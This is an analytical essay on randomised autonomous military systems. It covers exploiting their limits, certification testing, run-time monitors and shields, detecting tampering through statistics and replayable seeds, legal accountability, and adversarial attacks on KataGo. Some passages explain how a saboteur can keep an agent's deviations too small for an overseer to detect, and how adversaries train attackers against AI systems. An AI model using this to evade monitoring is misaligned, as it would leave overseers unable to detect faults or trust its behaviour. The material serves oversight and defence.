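The navy could build the conditions for success into the boat's limits, for instance by requiring it to stay within five minutes of both channels. A decoy could then no longer draw it too far east. But the boat would have less water to patrol and would be easier to find.

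Designers may not have had an enemy in mind when they set a system's original limits. When civilian robots and autonomous systems are bought for military use, the UK Ministry of Defence requires its staff to identify how military conditions differ from those the system was designed for, and draws particular attention to malign actions by an adversary.

### Widening, hiding or lifting the limits

The most direct way to reduce the disadvantage of limits is to add options. If engineers repair a fourth road that passes only fields, the supply vehicle again has three permitted routes, and the ambush rate falls back to one in three. This works even if the enemy knows about the new road, just as RAND found that additional ways of fighting need not be secret. But someone has to assess the effects of using each new option, and each one helps less than the one before. A larger patrol area may also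 contain more civilians.

Another possibility is to keep the limits secret. If the enemy doesn't know that the hospital road is closed to the vehicle and picks one of the three routes at random, the vehicle meets the ambush only one time in three, the same as it would without the rule. However, the enemy can find the hospital on a map and guess the rule. It can also infer the rule by watching the vehicle, because a vehicle that chose evenly at random among all three routes would have only about a 4% chance of avoiding the hospital road eight times in a row.

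Keeping the rule secret may also be worse for the patients, because an enemy who doesn't know that the vehicle never passes the hospital might put armed men there to wait for it. A commander might reasonably prefer to announce the rule and accept more ambushes elsewhere.

Finally, the system could need a person's approval before making a move that might change the effects. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters, including by learning during the mission, without human intervention. The US Department of Defense already has a similar rule for weapons that cannot stay within their limits.

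Letting a person approve exceptions to a limit can make the limit less useful to the enemy. Suppose an officer lets the vehicle use the hospital road on one trip in five, when the wing beside the road is empty. If the vehicle splits its other trips evenly between the first two routes, each gets 40% of the traffic, and the ambush rate falls from 50% to 40%. This works only if the enemy can't tell which trips the officer has approved. The exceptions also give the enemy a reason to watch the hospital road again.

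Asking for approval takes time and needs a working radio link. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine, most unmanned aircraft have a set procedure for when they lose contact, such as circling, returning to base or flying to a safe area. An enemy who knows the procedure could jam the link and wait where the aircraft is due to go. If the designer gave the aircraft three safe areas and had it pick one at random, the enemy would guess the right one a third of the time.

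## How can a system that acts at random be tested and certified?

A deterministic patrol boat will respond the same way each time it faces the same simulated raid, so one test shows how it handles that exact raid. A boat that chooses its moves at random might pass the first test and ram a ferry in the second. Each test is therefore only evidence of how often the boat fails, and the certifier has to decide how much evidence is enough.

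### How many trials are enough

If the boat fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would give that record only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure considerably raises the number of trials needed to establish the same bound.

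| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

Even a very good boat can do badly in such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The testers can then run more trials, but they must have set the stopping rule in advance. If they carry on until the figures look good, they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

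These numbers apply to one set of conditions. Four kinds of weather, three levels of traffic, and day or night make 24 combinations, or 72,000 trials at 3,000 each. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says the real number of combinations could easily be in the billions or trillions. It also warns that repeating one condition does not show how a system performs in the others. If a system acts at random, testers need to cover many conditions and also repeat each one many times.

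Testers of an autonomous boat can draw new conditions at random for each run. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the average failure rate over those conditions is probably below 1 in 1,000. A deterministic boat would need just as many runs to support that claim, since the weather and traffic vary anyway. Randomness in the boat's behavior adds to the work mainly when testers want to know about one particular situation, such as a raid that went wrong in an earlier trial.

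At an hour each, 3,000 trials at sea would take a single boat 125 days of nonstop running. The guidebook therefore recommends doing most of the testing in simulation and using a few realistic tests to check that the simulation gives the same results. If the simulator models something incorrectly, such as how radar behaves in rain, all 3,000 runs share the error, and more runs won't reveal it.

### Forcing the rare tactics

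Random testing is a poor way to examine something the boat seldom does. If the boat makes a high-speed dash in 1% of encounters, the chance of seeing no dash in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Even if the dash appears, it will probably do so only a few times, and testers would need about 30,000 runs to see 300 dashes.

It is much quicker to switch off the random draw and order the boat to dash 300 times. Testers can do the same for each of its other tactics, then weight each failure rate by how often the boat would use that tactic. In this invented example, the boat has two:

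| Tactic | Share of encounters | Forced runs | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patrol | 99% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.099% |
| High-speed dash | 1% | 300 | 30 | 10% | 0.1% |

The overall failure rate is about 0.2%, and half of the failures come from the dash, a tactic the boat rarely uses. In 3,300 ordinary runs, the testers would have seen about 33 dashes, of which about three failed, and they might have attributed those failures to chance.

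If the navy changes the odds, testers can also recalculate the overall failure rate without repeating the trials. Raising the share of dashes to 5%, for example, makes the rate 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. Even with forcing, testers need nearly 3,000 runs of the ordinary patrol to show that the overall rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the ordinary patrol accounts for almost everything the boat does.

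This works only if the designers have built in a way to override the random draw. The guidebook recommends an interface that lets testers override a system's control algorithms and alter its sensor readings. Testers also need to check the draw itself, because the weights are wrong if the software actually dashes 3% of the time.

Some failures depend on the order of the tactics. The boat might dash safely from a standstill but capsize if it dashes straight after a sharp turn. A boat that picks one of three tactics at each of ten decisions has 59,049 possible sequences, far too many to test one by one. But there are only nine ordered pairs of tactics, so testing each pair 300 times would take 2,700 runs. Testing only pairs would miss a fault that needs three particular tactics in a row.

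### Three ways to rely less on trials

In probabilistic model checking, engineers describe the system as a finite set of states with probabilities of moving between them. Software then calculates the chance of reaching a bad state, rather than estimating it by sampling.

Suppose the boat can be in the middle of its patrol area, at the edge or outside it. On each turn, the enemy may send a decoy. A decoy draws the boat from the middle to the edge with probability 0.2, or from the edge to the outside with probability 0.1. Otherwise the boat stays in the middle or returns there. If it starts in the middle, it can leave within three turns in two ways. It can reach the edge on the first turn and leave on the second, with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or do the same one turn later, with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016. If the enemy sends a decoy every turn, the total probability is 0.036, or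 3.6%, and the software can confirm that no other plan gives the enemy a higher chance of drawing the boat outside.

That figure holds even against an enemy who adapts, as long as the enemy can do only what the model allows. The 0.2 and 0.1 still have to be estimated, usually from trials. The number of states also grows very quickly with the number of variables. A model with 20 variables that each take ten values has 10²⁰ states. The guidebook recommends model checking, among other methods, but cautions that formal verification can be too expensive for very large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

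**Shields** check each action before the system carries it out. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced them for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Engineers write a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, and an algorithm works out which actions could lead to a violation. These include actions that are harmless now but would leave no safe action later.

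Alshiekh and colleagues described two shield designs. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses. The design affects how predictable the agent becomes. Suppose a boat turns left with probability 50%, goes straight with 30% and turns right with 20%, and a ferry appears on the left. If the shield removes the left turn and the boat keeps the remaining odds in proportion, it goes straight 60% of the time and right 40%. If the shield replaces every left turn with going straight, the boat goes straight 80% of the time. Both designs are equally safe for the ferry, but an enemy could predict the second boat more easily.

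If every action carries some risk, a strict shield may block them all. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues used probabilistic model checking to calculate the risk of each action and blocked those that were too risky compared with the safest one available.

**Run-time monitors** let a complicated controller run until the system gets close to a limit, then hand control to a simpler one. Suppose a boat travels at 15 metres per second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and must not leave the harbour. It needs 15² / (2 × 0.5) = 225 metres to stop. If the handover can take two seconds, the boat covers another 30 metres first, so the monitor must act at least 255 metres from the harbour mouth. Testers need to show that the monitor measures distance and speed correctly and that the simple controller always stops the boat in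 time, but they don't need to understand why the main controller was heading out to sea.

The guidebook calls this approach run-time assurance and describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software. With a validated wrapper, the department would accept weaker evidence about the software inside. This large concession makes sense for harm to ferries, which the wrapper can prevent. It makes less sense for the boat's usefulness in a fight, since a raider could crowd the boat to make it stop. An enemy could also learn a fixed fallback, as with the procedures that aircraft follow when they lose contact. Choosing at random among several fallbacks would mean verifying all of them.

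The boundary may also be hard to define. A real limit might depend on speed, waves, nearby vessels and the state of the engine together, rather than on one number such as stopping distance. Handovers can also be dangerous. The guidebook describes a team that examined an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network that had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including inadequate protection of the aircraft's flight limits and a possibly unsafe handover to the human pilot. The findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

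### Testing against an opponent that learns

Three thousand wins over a scripted raider put a bound on the boat's failure rate against that script, but not against a raider who has watched the boat and changed plan. KataGo had beaten nearly everyone before a specially trained attacker began winning almost every game against it. The weighted failure rate of 0.2% has the same weakness because it assumes that the boat dashes in 1% of encounters. An enemy who learns what provokes a dash can provoke one every time and face a boat that fails 10% of the time.

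Forced trials can help here if testers also vary the enemy's actions. In this invented example, the boat is equally likely to patrol either channel, and the figures are the share of raids that succeed.

| Boat's tactic | Raid through the east | Raid through the west | Decoy in the east, then raid through the west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol the east channel | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Patrol the west channel | 70% | 10% | 20% |
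| Average at equal odds | 40% | 40% | 50% |

A tester who used the three raids equally often would report that 43% succeed. An enemy who learned the odds would always use the decoy and succeed 50% of the time. The navy should plan for the 50%, and it can use the same data to reduce it. If the boat patrols the east channel on five nights in twelve, the decoy and the eastern raid each succeed 45% of the time, and the western raid succeeds less often.

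The table covers only the raids that somebody thought to include. Adversarial testing looks for others, for example by training an attacker against the boat's software in simulation. To measure the failure rate, testers should stop the attacker from learning after training, then run fresh trials against it. The simple formula for the failure rate doesn't apply while the attacker is still learning, because the trials are not repetitions of the same experiment.

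A test attacker can miss a weakness, so a certificate should record how much the attacker knew and how many attempts it had. Finding no successful attack in a million simulated raids with full access to the software is much stronger evidence than finding none in a week of exercises.

The guidebook recommends using simulated enemy forces and AI to probe a system repeatedly for weaknesses. It also recommends using red teams, people who play the enemy, once the system is in service. It acknowledges that the assumed enemy may not behave like the real one. Foreign militaries conceal their plans and tactics and deliberately mislead American observers, so testers have little realistic data.

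### American test guidance

The guidebook on autonomous systems advises on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. It also recommends certifying a system for one task at a time, much as a trainee pilot qualifies step by step. A navy could certify the patrol boat to shadow unknown vessels in daylight, then add night patrols once it has the evidence. Testers would then have fewer conditions to cover before the navy could start using the boat. An earlier volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that use AI more generally.

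Operational testing comes later and determines whether a finished system works in realistic conditions with ordinary users. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires testers to consider stochastic behaviour, but the kind it describes arises in training, when the same data can produce a different model each time. A boat that deliberately randomises its tactics poses a different problem because the same finished model will act differently from one run to the next.

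The manual also tells testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions. If they judged a boat on whether users could predict every turn, a well-randomised one would score badly even though it was working as designed. It would be better to test whether the crew can predict the range of things the boat might do, the odds of each and the likely results.

A larger gap is that the manual's December 2024 version excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning is the method behind most of the game-playing and air-combat agents that attackers have exploited. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons still requires testing for weapons that use these methods, but the manual gives testers no agreed procedure. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research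 and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue that military certification in general has a similar problem because its procedures were designed for conventional weapons. They warn that a weapon tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics even if its training covered both.

### The cuts to the operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons, does much of the independent checking. Under the directive, the office approves operational test plans for autonomous weapons in major programmes and evaluates whether the weapons have met the standards for realistic testing, including testing against possible enemy action.

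Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office on 27 May 2025. The Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

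The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results between January and June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with too much work and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. An August 2026 letter from two Democratic legislators, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), quotes GAO's figures. Authorised civilian posts, including unfilled ones, fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. Staff also lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months.

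The office also oversees few of the fastest-moving programmes. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes using a streamlined route for fielding new equipment, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. According to the letter, GAO was concerned that the armed services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing.

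None of this shows that a badly tested autonomous weapon has reached the field. The services still run their own tests, and a programme can leave the oversight list for good reasons. But someone has to ask whether 3,000 runs without a failure used a realistic opponent, and an official with too many programmes and no background in the subject is less likely to do so.

Outsiders also have less information, because by the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the legislators were demanding an explanation. A published account of how a weapon fails could help an enemy, which is a good reason for secrecy, but that reason is weaker for these reports because the office had already cleared them for release and anyone could have copied them.

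### How civil aviation does it

For large passenger aircraft, American and European regulators want catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which usually means no more than about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this in flight would take three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years.

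Regulators therefore let manufacturers calculate the figure for physical parts, from component failure rates and the number of backups, instead of demonstrating it by flying. For software, regulators look mainly at how carefully the manufacturer developed it. Under the industry standard DO-178C, engineers trace the code to written requirements, and for the most critical software they test that each condition in a decision can change its outcome. These checks suit hand-written rules but reveal little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers and hardly at all on branches in the code.

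Aviation has turned to some of the same remedies as the military. ASTM's standard F3269 covers the use of run-time assurance to keep complex aircraft functions within safe bounds. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use.

A civil manufacturer also needs a certificate from a regulator that is not its customer, whereas a defence ministry buys, tests and approves its own weapons. A formally independent regulator can still approve an unsafe design. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX with flight-control software that could act on a single faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

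A failure rate per flight hour is meaningful in civil aviation because storms and worn parts do not adapt to the aircraft's design. Regulators can use past flights to estimate how often an airliner will meet severe icing, but a navy can't estimate this way how often its boat will meet a particular decoy, because the enemy will use that decoy more often if it works.

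## What does randomness cost oversight and accountability?

Overseers have to keep watching a system after it passes its tests, because parts wear out and enemies may tamper with the software. Suppose the uncrewed supply vehicle always takes the same road to its outpost. If it takes another road one morning, its overseer can tell at once that something is wrong. If the vehicle instead picks one of four roads at random each morning, with equal odds, no single trip can reveal a fault, because any of the four could be the correct choice.

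### Telling a fault from a fair draw

The overseer can still count how often the vehicle takes each road. Suppose a fault makes it take one road on 35% of trips instead of 25%, and the overseer uses a standard test that raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy vehicles. To have an 80% chance of catching the fault, the overseer needs about

[(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

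trips, where *p*₀ is the intended share and *p*₁ the actual one. Here that comes to 157.

| Actual share of trips on the favoured road | Trips needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 610 |
| 35% | about 157 |
| 50% | about 26 |

A vehicle that is completely stuck on one road is much easier to spot, since a healthy one would take the same road four times in a row only once in 64 tries. But at one trip a day, 157 trips take more than five months. If an enemy has tampered with the vehicle and waits on the favoured road every day, they can carry out about 16 more ambushes before the overseer is likely to notice.

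Pooling the records of 20 vehicles would cut the wait to eight days if they all had the same fault, but would hardly help if an enemy had tampered with only one. Testing each vehicle separately causes about two false alarms for every 40 healthy vehicles.

A careful saboteur can also keep the change small. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) applies a general statistical limit to agents that try to deceive a supervisor. For any test, the false-alarm rate plus the missed-fault rate is at least ½e^(−*nD*), where *n* is the number of trips and *D* measures how far the actual odds differ from the intended ones. If the faulty vehicle splits its other trips evenly, *D* is about 0.025, so after ten trips the two error rates add up to at least about 39%.

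### Keeping friendly forces out of the way

Friendly forces also need to know where a system will be. If a drone always flies the same route, artillery crews have to keep their fire out of one corridor. If it picks one of four routes at random and nobody tells the crews which, they have to keep their fire out of all four or risk hitting it.

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) imagines a commander who confines a tank-hunting weapon to one stretch of road and sets up roadblocks to keep civilians out. If the weapon instead chose at random among four stretches, the commander would need roadblocks on all four, or the soldiers would have to know in advance which one it would use.

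Each additional person who knows the draw makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 18% with ten people and about 33% with 20. When the chance is roughly 33%, the guard with two gates would do just as well by standing at the more valuable one every day.

A commander could give friendly units less precise information, such as which two of the four roads to avoid. The units could then use the other two safely, but an enemy who learned of the warning could ambush the vehicle half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

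### Who answers for a random draw?

Suppose a commander sends a tank-hunting weapon out at night to search one of four stretches of road. The weapon picks the stretch at random so that enemy tank crews won't know which one to avoid. Three have no civilians at night. The fourth passes a quarry where a night shift works one night in ten. Tests have shown that the weapon can't tell a bulldozer from a tank. One night the weapon picks the fourth stretch while the shift is working, attacks a bulldozer and kills the driver.

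If the weapon always attacks a bulldozer it finds, the chance of this is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%, on any one mission, and the chance of at least one such attack over 40 missions is 64%. A commander who had read the test results and knew about the night shift could foresee that someone might die, though not when.

Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk. People might disagree about whether 2.5% is substantial, but the risk is hard to justify when the commander could have excluded the quarry from the random draw. As with the weapon that might strike either of two radars, leaving the choice to chance doesn't excuse an attack the commander could not lawfully have ordered.

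A criminal conviction would be harder to obtain. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires that the accused meant to cause a result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A 2.5% risk is far too low to count as such knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required less, accepting recklessness for attacks on civilians.

Commanders can also be criminally liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine, called command responsibility, doesn't fit a weapon exactly, because a weapon can't commit a crime. But Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues that the duties behind it still apply. Commanders must seek out reasonably available information, which here would include the quarry's working hours. After an unexpected strike, they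 must find out what happened and try to prevent another, which Miller would no longer consider truly unforeseeable.

Randomness makes it easier to neglect the duty to prevent a repeat. If the commander changes nothing after the driver's death, the next 30 missions still have a 47% chance of passing without another death, and the commander may conclude that the problem has gone away.

Some lawyers fear that cases like this leave a responsibility gap, where nobody can be held to account. *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (Scherer, 2016) describes a hypothetical weapon that has learned from earlier fighting in the Caucasus. It mistakes a house in Sana'a for a sniper's nest and kills ten civilians. A general, a major and a lieutenant had all given similar orders before without incident. Scherer argues that general foreseeability is not enough to establish command responsibility. An officer must have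 had information warning of that kind of violation, and it is doubtful that any of the three did.

Scherer's argument is about learning, but randomness could widen the gap in a similar way. If a weapon randomly uses some tactic on 1% of missions, an officer who has sent it out 50 times has about a 60% chance of never having seen that tactic, and can also say that somebody else set the odds.

Wood (2026) argues that people remain responsible when they knowingly use a weapon with uncertain effects. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing knows that civilians may be inside, and can't predict exactly where the fragments will go. The soldier still controls the grenade and is responsible for throwing it. Wood says the same of a combatant who uses a weapon knowing that it may mistake bulldozers for tanks. If a weapon's effects are too unpredictable, the user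 may have breached the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets, but has not lost control of it.

Wood's argument applies only to weapons that don't keep learning in the field and whose users understand them well enough to reasonably foresee what they will do. Scherer's weapon keeps learning, so Wood and Scherer disagree less than they first appear to.

Wood's view seems right when the draw is among options the commander has examined. A commander who approves a one-in-four chance of searching near the quarry has the warning that Scherer's officers lacked. But the commander has to know what each option involves, and a signature on a list of odds is little evidence that anyone checked when the night shift works.

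*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests a way to make such approvals more careful. On this account, people are morally responsible for a decision only if they had the knowledge and ability to make it and could reasonably foresee its consequences. Devitt proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" before a mission, after working with the system in simulations and trials. The directive is modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer choose.

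The directive for a weapon that acts at random could list each possible action, its odds and the reasons for accepting its effects. Someone would then have had to write an entry for the quarry. If that person left out the night shift, investigators would know whose mistake to look into.

### Replaying the draw

Investigators would also want to know whether the weapon drew the fourth stretch at random, or whether a fault or an intruder sent it there. If the weapon recorded its seed and everything it sensed, they could rerun the software and reproduce the draw.

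Seeds can also solve much of the problem of spotting faults. An overseer with a copy of the supply vehicle's seed can calculate which road it should take each morning, so a single wrong turn again reveals a fault. *DiFR* (2025) uses the same idea to check that a company is running a language model correctly. A trusted copy of the model predicts the output using the same seed, which leaves the company very little room to return anything else.

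A dispute over tax audits tested this kind of replay. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects some tax returns at random for intrusive audits. According to Federal Times' *Tax audits of Comey, McCabe were random, inspector general says* (2022), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) began a review after a newspaper reported that former FBI director James Comey had been selected for one of these audits.

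TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) explains how the draw worked. The draw used a seed to generate 200 million random numbers between 0 and 1. The software gave each return one of these numbers and selected the return if its number was no higher than a set rate. For 2017 returns, the chance of selection ranged from 1 in 58,692 to 1 in 138, depending on the type of return. A contractor who had not worked on the original selections reran several months of them with the original seeds and got the same returns.

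While doing this, the contractor found a programming error from 2010. The software kept going back to an earlier place in the list instead of giving each tax return a fresh number. The selections were still random, which may be why nobody had noticed. Matching the results could not have exposed the error, because the replay used the same faulty program. Overseers who check a vehicle against its seed would miss this kind of error for the same reason.

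TIGTA was less satisfied with the next step, in which the IRS cut each year's sample from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000. Officials didn't record the new seeds before using them, so they could have tried several and kept one they liked. If each of the 10,954 returns in the 2019 sample had an equal chance of staying in, someone who wanted to keep a particular taxpayer in the sample would have needed fewer than three tries on average. TIGTA found no misconduct but could not rule out the risk.

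### Proving that nobody chose the result

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. Software turns a secret number and a random key into a short code, which the owner gives to an outside inspector. In practice, nobody can work out the number from the code or find a different number that fits it. When the owner later reveals the number and the key, the inspector can check that they produce the same code.

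On its own, a commitment doesn't stop the owner from trying many seeds before sealing one. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* solves this problem for random searches at an airport. A navy could use the same method for a patrol boat:

1. The navy picks a secret number, *R*, and gives the inspector a commitment to it.
2. The inspector rolls dice to get a second number, *Q*, and tells the navy.
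3. The navy adds *R* and *Q* to make the seed and loads it into the boat.
4. After the mission, the navy reveals *R*. The inspector checks it against the commitment, adds *Q* and replays the boat's choices.

The navy can't control the draw, because it fixed *R* before it knew *Q*. An enemy who learns *Q* still can't predict what the boat will do without *R*.

The boat's records also need protection. In a sealed log, each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the next entry's code no longer matches. If the boat regularly sends its latest code to the inspector, the navy can't rewrite the whole log without detection either. But an entry may be false when it is first recorded. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), which deals with AI systems that take in outside data, points out that a replay checks only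 for consistency with the recorded value, not whether the event occurred. If the log contains a radar contact, the inspector can confirm that the boat responded to it as designed, but not that anything was there.

Inspectors may be able to check that a secret rule was followed without seeing it. Princeton CITP describes an airport that always searches people on a watchlist and searches everyone else with 5% probability. Cryptography can let passengers verify that the airport applied its rule correctly without learning whether they were on the list. In principle, a navy could show an outside court that its boat followed the approved odds without publishing them.

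### The stolen seed

If one seed determines the supply vehicle's route for a whole year, an enemy who steals the seed could raise the ambush rate from 25% to 100% until somebody notices. Using a new seed for each trip limits the damage, as long as the vehicle doesn't carry the seeds for future trips. An enemy who captures the vehicle then learns only the rest of that trip's route.

An enemy would also want to steal the overseer's copies of the seeds. The army could withhold each seed until the trip is over. The overseer would then discover a wrong turn a day late, which is still far better than waiting five months for the statistics.

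The vehicle can instead draw its route from physical noise in an electronic circuit and record the draws. An enemy then has no seed to steal, and investigators can still run a replay from the recorded draws. But the overseer can no longer calculate what the vehicle should have done, so subtle tampering becomes hard to detect again.

### What a replay can't explain

A replay of the quarry attack would fully explain why the weapon searched the fourth stretch. Investigators would see that the random number fell in the range assigned to that stretch, and they could look up who had approved the range. If a neural network identified the targets, they would probably see it label the bulldozer a tank again, but they might not learn why. The label might even change if the network had scored the two labels almost equally, because, as *DiFR* notes, numerical noise often makes the same model give slightly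 different results when rerun.

This difference affects what the commander can do next. The commander can remove the quarry from the draw with one change to a list. But according to Miller, if investigators can't explain an AI system's unexpected decision, commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. Banning random tactics would not solve this problem, because investigators would have faced the same unexplained label if a commander had sent the weapon to the quarry on a fixed schedule.

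## Can frequent updates keep a system ahead of its enemies?

A navy can also protect its patrol boat by changing the software before an enemy has learned enough to exploit it. Suppose an enemy needs 10 days of watching to find a trick, and every 30 days the navy installs a new version that makes the trick useless. The boat is safe for the first 10 days of each cycle and exposed for the other 20, or two-thirds of the time. With weekly updates, the enemy would never get the 10 days it needs.

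This assumes every update forces the enemy to start again. If the enemy can adapt its old trick to each new version in two days, weekly updates leave the boat exposed for five days in seven, or 71% of the time. That is slightly worse than monthly updates that force the enemy to start again.

An update may also erase only part of what the enemy knows. Suppose the enemy needs *L* days' worth of knowledge to find a working trick, the navy updates every *U* days, and each update erases a share *w* of what the enemy knows. The enemy's knowledge just before each update settles at a level *K*, where the update erases as much as the enemy learned since the last one, so *wK* = *U* and *K* = *U*/*w*. The enemy never finds a working trick if *U*/*w* is less than *L*. When *L* is 10 days, weekly updates must each erase more than 70% of the enemy's knowledge, and daily updates more than 10%. Monthly updates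 can't prevent the enemy from finding a working trick even if they erase everything it knows.

The navy may not know what to change until the enemy has used the trick. If it then needs *R* days to find the cause and write, test and install a fix, the boat is exposed for *R*/(*R* + *L*) of the time.

| Days the navy needs for a repair | Exposure if the enemy needs 10 days to find the next trick | Exposure if the enemy needs 2 days |
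|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 94% |
| 7 | 41% | 78% |
| 1 | 9% | 33% |

### Three repairs to KataGo

KataGo shows how much an attacker has to relearn after a repair. David Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022 to counter the ring attack. They made up 0.08% of its practice games at first and a few tenths of a percent later. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others.

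Wu's repair stopped the original attacker, so the researchers trained new ones against the strongest KataGo version from the end of 2023. One won 65% of games with a variant of the ring attack. Another exploited a new weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped it from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, but the researchers beat the May 2024 version with a larger, oblong ring.

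The second repair took nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time. To test whether it had learned anything more general, they trained a separate attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo. That attacker also settled on a strategy based on a ring.

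The third repair replaced the type of neural network. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu suspected that this caused its trouble with large rings. The researchers trained a new program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the new program without further training, and a much larger share after training against it.

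| Repair | New attack | Program's search steps ("visits") per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (Dec 2023 version) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Both of those attacks added (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
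| Same version | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same version | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New type of network | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs gave KataGo some protection. The original attacker had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, while the separately trained attacker won only 4% at the same number of visits and stopped improving. But none of the repairs forced attackers to find an entirely new method, because the same general idea kept working with rings of a different size or shape. A human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

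Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing power to find weaknesses as the defending side used to repair them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but someone would have to find those attacks first.

The attackers could query each new version without limit as soon as it existed. An enemy who steals every update could do the same, but one watching from shore would have to encounter the updated boat at sea. Even a small change might then delay that enemy by weeks.

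### How quickly armed forces adapt

In Ukraine, countermeasures have sometimes arrived within weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the hit rate of Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, had fallen from 70% to 6% in about six weeks as Russia adapted its jamming. By the formula for exposure, if a force updated such a weapon once a year, the weapon would be largely ineffective for most of that year. New software might not have been enough, though, because the shell depended on satellite signals that Russia could jam.

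Jamming also threatens drones that need a constant link to an operator. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, Ukrainian forces now routinely use AI to help drones navigate and recognise targets. Ukraine has about 400 types of drones and uses hundreds of thousands every month. A force that uses drones this quickly can put new software into the next batch instead of updating old ones, and with so many types, a trick that works on one may fail on many others. Developers have also expanded Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, since 2016 by adding functions as soldiers asked for them.

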